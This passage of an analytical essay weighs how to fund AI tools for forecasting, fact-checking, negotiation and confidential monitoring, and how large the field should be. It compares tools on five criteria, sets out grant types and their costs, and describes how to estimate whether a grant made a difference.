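Some critics think forecasting has already received too much funding. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that the field receives tens of millions of dollars a year and has taken up thousands of person-years. Its author accepts that it can be reasonable to make risky grants in the hope of a large benefit, but only if funders stop when the benefit does not appear. Forecasting researchers reply that important decision-makers, including some in US national security, have used their work, but that they cannot share the details.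 Much of this time and money went to human forecasting, so the criticism applies less directly to AI tools.

The record for coordination tools is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for 2021 to 2025. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* shows that it was still supporting doctoral students in 2026. One of them studies how AI could help people with different values reach agreement. This is mostly basic research, several steps from a product.

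Large grants are available to established organisations doing related work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than twice the amount planned for the call for proposals. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not build decision-making tools, although Coefficient Giving also gave it $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. These grants fit the view in the hackathon notes that teams able to use money are scarcer than money.

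### How many people should work on this

Forethought and 80,000 Hours seem to disagree widely about how large the field should be. In 2025 Forethought wanted about 30% of the people working on existential risk to focus on AI applications, and thought the share could easily exceed half later. 80,000 Hours wanted a few hundred people. It recommends the work only "sometimes" and ranks it below its top priorities.

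Part of the gap arises because Forethought's 30% also includes people working on its "risk-targeted" tools, such as automated AI safety research. If 3,000 people work on existential risk, Forethought would want 900 of them on AI applications. If two thirds of those 900 worked on risk-targeted tools, 300 would be left for epistemic and coordination tools, which is about the number 80,000 Hours wants.

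Forethought's figure could also include people who stay in their current jobs. Forethought asks specialists in every area to prepare their own work for automation, for example by writing down examples of good work and splitting projects into self-contained tasks. A biosecurity researcher could do this without joining a new organisation.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours disagree about how much an extra person can achieve. Forethought expects AI to do a growing share of all important work, so someone who directs that labour well could achieve more than someone who does the research personally. It also thinks newcomers can work on many tools in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for influence over a few important decisions. 80,000 Hours, which advises individuals on their careers, sees few jobs in this area and a real chance that a newcomer's project will fail or do harm. It would rather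 have a first group of careful, entrepreneurial people find out what works, but says it may be underrating the field.

The experience of 2025 supports a gradual start, because the field had too few founders to give hundreds of newcomers useful work straight away. But AI has since made software much cheaper to write, so even if the field needs fewer programmers, it could probably use more people to collect expert judgements, test tools and work with institutions.

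Headcount also determines the budget. If each person costs $200,000 a year, including expenses, 300 people would cost $60 million a year, at least six times Coefficient Giving's entire planned call. Forethought's 900 would cost $180 million a year, although companies and governments would pay some of them. A new funder could reasonably start at about $10 million a year, enough for 50 people at the same rate, and increase the budget once it has to turn down good projects.

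### Choosing between tools

80,000 Hours recommends projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous capabilities, and that help more than they harm. Finnveden's work for Forethought adds a fourth criterion, that a project's value should last. The fifth comes from Coefficient Giving, which favoured applicants who had worked with important decision-makers or could show that such people wanted the project. The table applies these five criteria to five tools, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

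| Tool | Weak market? | Adds little to dangerous capabilities? | More help than harm? | Lasting value? | Reachable user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General forecasting | No | Mostly | Yes | Low for software, higher for test data | Yes, mainly businesses |
| Conditional forecasting on AI policy | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Medium | Yes, but few |
| Fact-checking | Partly | Yes | Probably | Medium | Yes |
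| Negotiation | Only for public agreements | Yes for platforms, less so for trained agents | Depends on who has it | Low for software, higher for bargaining rules | Businesses now, governments later |
| Confidential monitoring | Yes | Yes | Unclear | High for hardware | Not yet |

Traders and other businesses already pay for general forecasting, and new models soon catch up with specialised software. Most work on forecasting tools uses existing models, so it adds little to what those models can do. Accurate forecasts also help most users make fewer mistakes. Some experts would dispute the "no" under "weak market", because few customers will pay for a forecast about 2040. That is a good reason to fund long-range tests and data, though only a weak reason to fund another general forecaster.

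Conditional forecasting on AI policy has a weaker market but is more useful for decisions. Coefficient Giving points out that news of a candidate's chances rising from 45% to 60% gives most people no clear reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a government can compare it with forecasts for other taxes. Coefficient Giving also wanted software to break vague questions into parts that someone can later check. For an AI licensing law, the parts might include how many developers would apply, how many would move abroad and how many accidents they would report.

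The main doubt about the tool is that training a model for such forecasts might also improve its planning. Coefficient Giving thought its own grants would probably do more good than harm, because they were small and funded specific uses rather than basic model improvements. 80,000 Hours is more worried about planning. A funder could avoid most of the disagreement by funding questions and tests before training. The tool rates only "medium" on lasting value because policies change, but a good set of past decisions and their results would stay useful for years. The tool's few users are officials who work on AI, safety staff at AI companies, and charitable funders.

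The market provides some fact-checking but does little about subtle bias. Fact-checking tools add little to dangerous capabilities, and many people would benefit from them, but only if they trust the checker. One reader of Forethought's newsletter expects half the public to see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, and suggests building a separate model with completely public training data. That model would be expensive and would soon fall behind the leading ones, so public tests of existing models look like a better use of charitable money.

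A single verdict can also hide uncertainty. FLF notes that six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence about COVID-19's origins differed by 23 orders of magnitude. A tool that showed which assumptions caused the differences would help readers more than one that gave only a verdict, and people could keep adding to the evidence it records. Experts who want quick corrections on social media would put less weight on this and more on speed.

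A charity could pay for tools that help with public agreements, but it has little reason to help businesses renegotiate supplier contracts. Good rules for a neutral mediator should stay useful after the software for running a negotiation goes out of date. Forethought is more hopeful about these tools than the experimental evidence so far justifies. A funder worried about collusion would support only tools that leave the final agreement public.

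Confidential monitoring has almost no market, and its hardware takes a long time to develop, so an early start is valuable. The work is mostly about secure computers and records, so it adds little to what AI models can do. Its harm is rated "Unclear" because people could misuse the same secrecy. No government has yet agreed to use such a system. People who expect a treaty within a few years would fund it heavily, while those who think a treaty is very unlikely would put the money elsewhere. A smaller first step would be to build on work like Epoch AI's data-centre tracker, since an outside list would help inspectors notice when a government's records leave out a data centre.

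A bad result on one criterion can cancel good results on the others, so counting the favourable entries is a poor way to choose. For example, if a company is about to build the same tool, a grant achieves almost nothing, however safe and useful the tool is. On these criteria, conditional forecasting on AI policy is the strongest candidate for funding now, starting with test questions. Confidential monitoring is the best candidate for funders who can wait years for a result.

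### What the money can buy

The right kind of grant depends on what is limiting the tool. The table shows roughly what $500,000 might buy, assuming staff cost $200,000 a year and experts charge $100 an hour.

| Type of grant | What $500,000 might buy | What remains when a better model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool | Two or three people for a year | Knowledge of what users want, and perhaps some customers |
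| A dataset or benchmark | 2,500 decisions, with two experts spending an hour on each | The judgements, until they end up in models' training data |
| Independent evaluation | A small team that tests new models for a year | Methods and a published record |
| Adoption work | Two or three people helping an agency to use a tool | Contacts, approvals and trained staff |
| Influence over AI companies' computing power | Research, demonstrations and meetings | Whatever commitment the company keeps |

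Building a tool makes the most sense when nobody knows whether people want it. Coefficient Giving accepted applications from companies but set a higher standard for them than for charities, which is sensible because a company with a promising product can often raise money elsewhere.

A funder of datasets and benchmarks has to avoid paying for something that already exists. Coefficient Giving would have paid for another test of forecasting accuracy only if applicants could show it improved on ForecastBench, the Metaculus contests and similar projects. It was more interested in tests of whether forecasts are relevant to decisions. Forethought suggests a prize for better benchmarks may sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly. A prize lets a funder draw on ideas from people it has never met, but entrants who don't win cover their own costs.

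Evaluation needs steady funding, because last year's results are a poor guide to this year's models. Coefficient Giving wanted evaluators to publish their results and update them as new models came out, hoping that AI companies would compete to improve. One of its suggested tests checks whether the reasons a model gives for a forecast actually affected it. If a model gives a treaty a low chance and cites an election result as the reason, the tester changes the election result and sees whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, an official who reads the model's explanation learns little about how the model reached its answer.

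Adoption work is worth funding only once a tool is good enough to use. It may then be the best use of the money, especially if it pays for a permanent owner inside an organisation, which the US intelligence agencies' prediction market never had. FLF's plan to use its competitors' tools is a cheap form of adoption work. It allows a funder to use a tool for real decisions without waiting for a government to approve it.

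Persuading AI companies to give these tools computing power offers the largest possible gain. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research, moving 0.1% of it to one of these tools is worth $10 million a year, as much as the upper limit of Coefficient Giving's whole call. Forethought wants people to build support for such decisions now, though a company could later reverse them. A company is more likely to agree if the charity brings a project that is ready to run, so the other kinds of grant may have to come first.

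### Finding out whether a grant made a difference

A funder can see when a tool arrived, but not when it would have arrived without the grant. The easiest way to estimate this is to write down predictions before deciding whether to fund it. Coefficient Giving's staff often record the probabilities of different results from a grant, then use the outcomes to improve their judgement. To estimate how much a grant changes the timing, they would also need to predict when the tool would arrive if they refused.

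Suppose a panel predicts that a tool will come into use in month 12 with a grant and in month 20 without one. The funder pays, and the tool comes into use in month 12. The estimated gain of eight months depends on the second prediction, which the funder can partly test by following the projects it turned down. If the panel expected those to come into use in month 20 on average and they did so in month 16, it was too pessimistic by four months. Correcting for this cuts the estimated gain to four months. Even that may be too high, because the rejected projects were probably weaker, and a stronger team might have found other money sooner.

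Predictions should also be about the results that matter, such as whether a tool will arrive earlier or help anyone. FLF estimated a 75% chance that a winner of its $50,000 prize would get an offer of further paid work. Anyone can check this later, but it is mainly a prediction about what FLF will do.

Choosing at random would give a fairer comparison. If 20 proposals are good enough and there is money for ten, the funder could pick ten by lottery and compare them with the other ten. But completion dates vary widely. If they typically differ from the average by eight months, comparing ten projects with ten gives a margin of error of about seven months. Reliably detecting a three-month gain would take about 110 projects in each group. At $500,000 each, the funded half alone would cost $55 million, so no funder in this field could run the experiment with whole projects.

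Datasets are easier to compare because the funder can divide them by subject. It could list 40 types of policy question, choose 20 at random, and pay for training data on only those. Evaluators would test each new model on fresh questions of all 40 types. General progress in AI would raise scores on both halves, so a difference between them would suggest that the data had helped. If models score 6 points higher on the funded types, and scores on the others are rising by 2 points a month, the data have brought the higher scores forward by about three months. The method would underestimate the gain if training on the funded types also improved answers to the rest.

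Later users provide a third kind of evidence. A funder can find out which developers tested their systems on a benchmark, what they changed afterwards and whether they had already planned those changes. Download counts show little by comparison. The funder should start asking when developers begin using the benchmark, because people who hope for another grant may later exaggerate how much the first one helped. For *DeliberationBench*, the most useful evidence would be that an AI company changed a model because of a poor result.

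A tool's effect is harder to judge when its users are secret. If an intelligence agency changes a decision because of a forecast, the developer may be unable to mention it, and the funder must either trust the developer or ignore what could be the grant's most important effect. An independent reviewer with security clearance could check the agency's records and report only whether the forecast changed the decision and whether the agency would have learned the same thing in time from another source.
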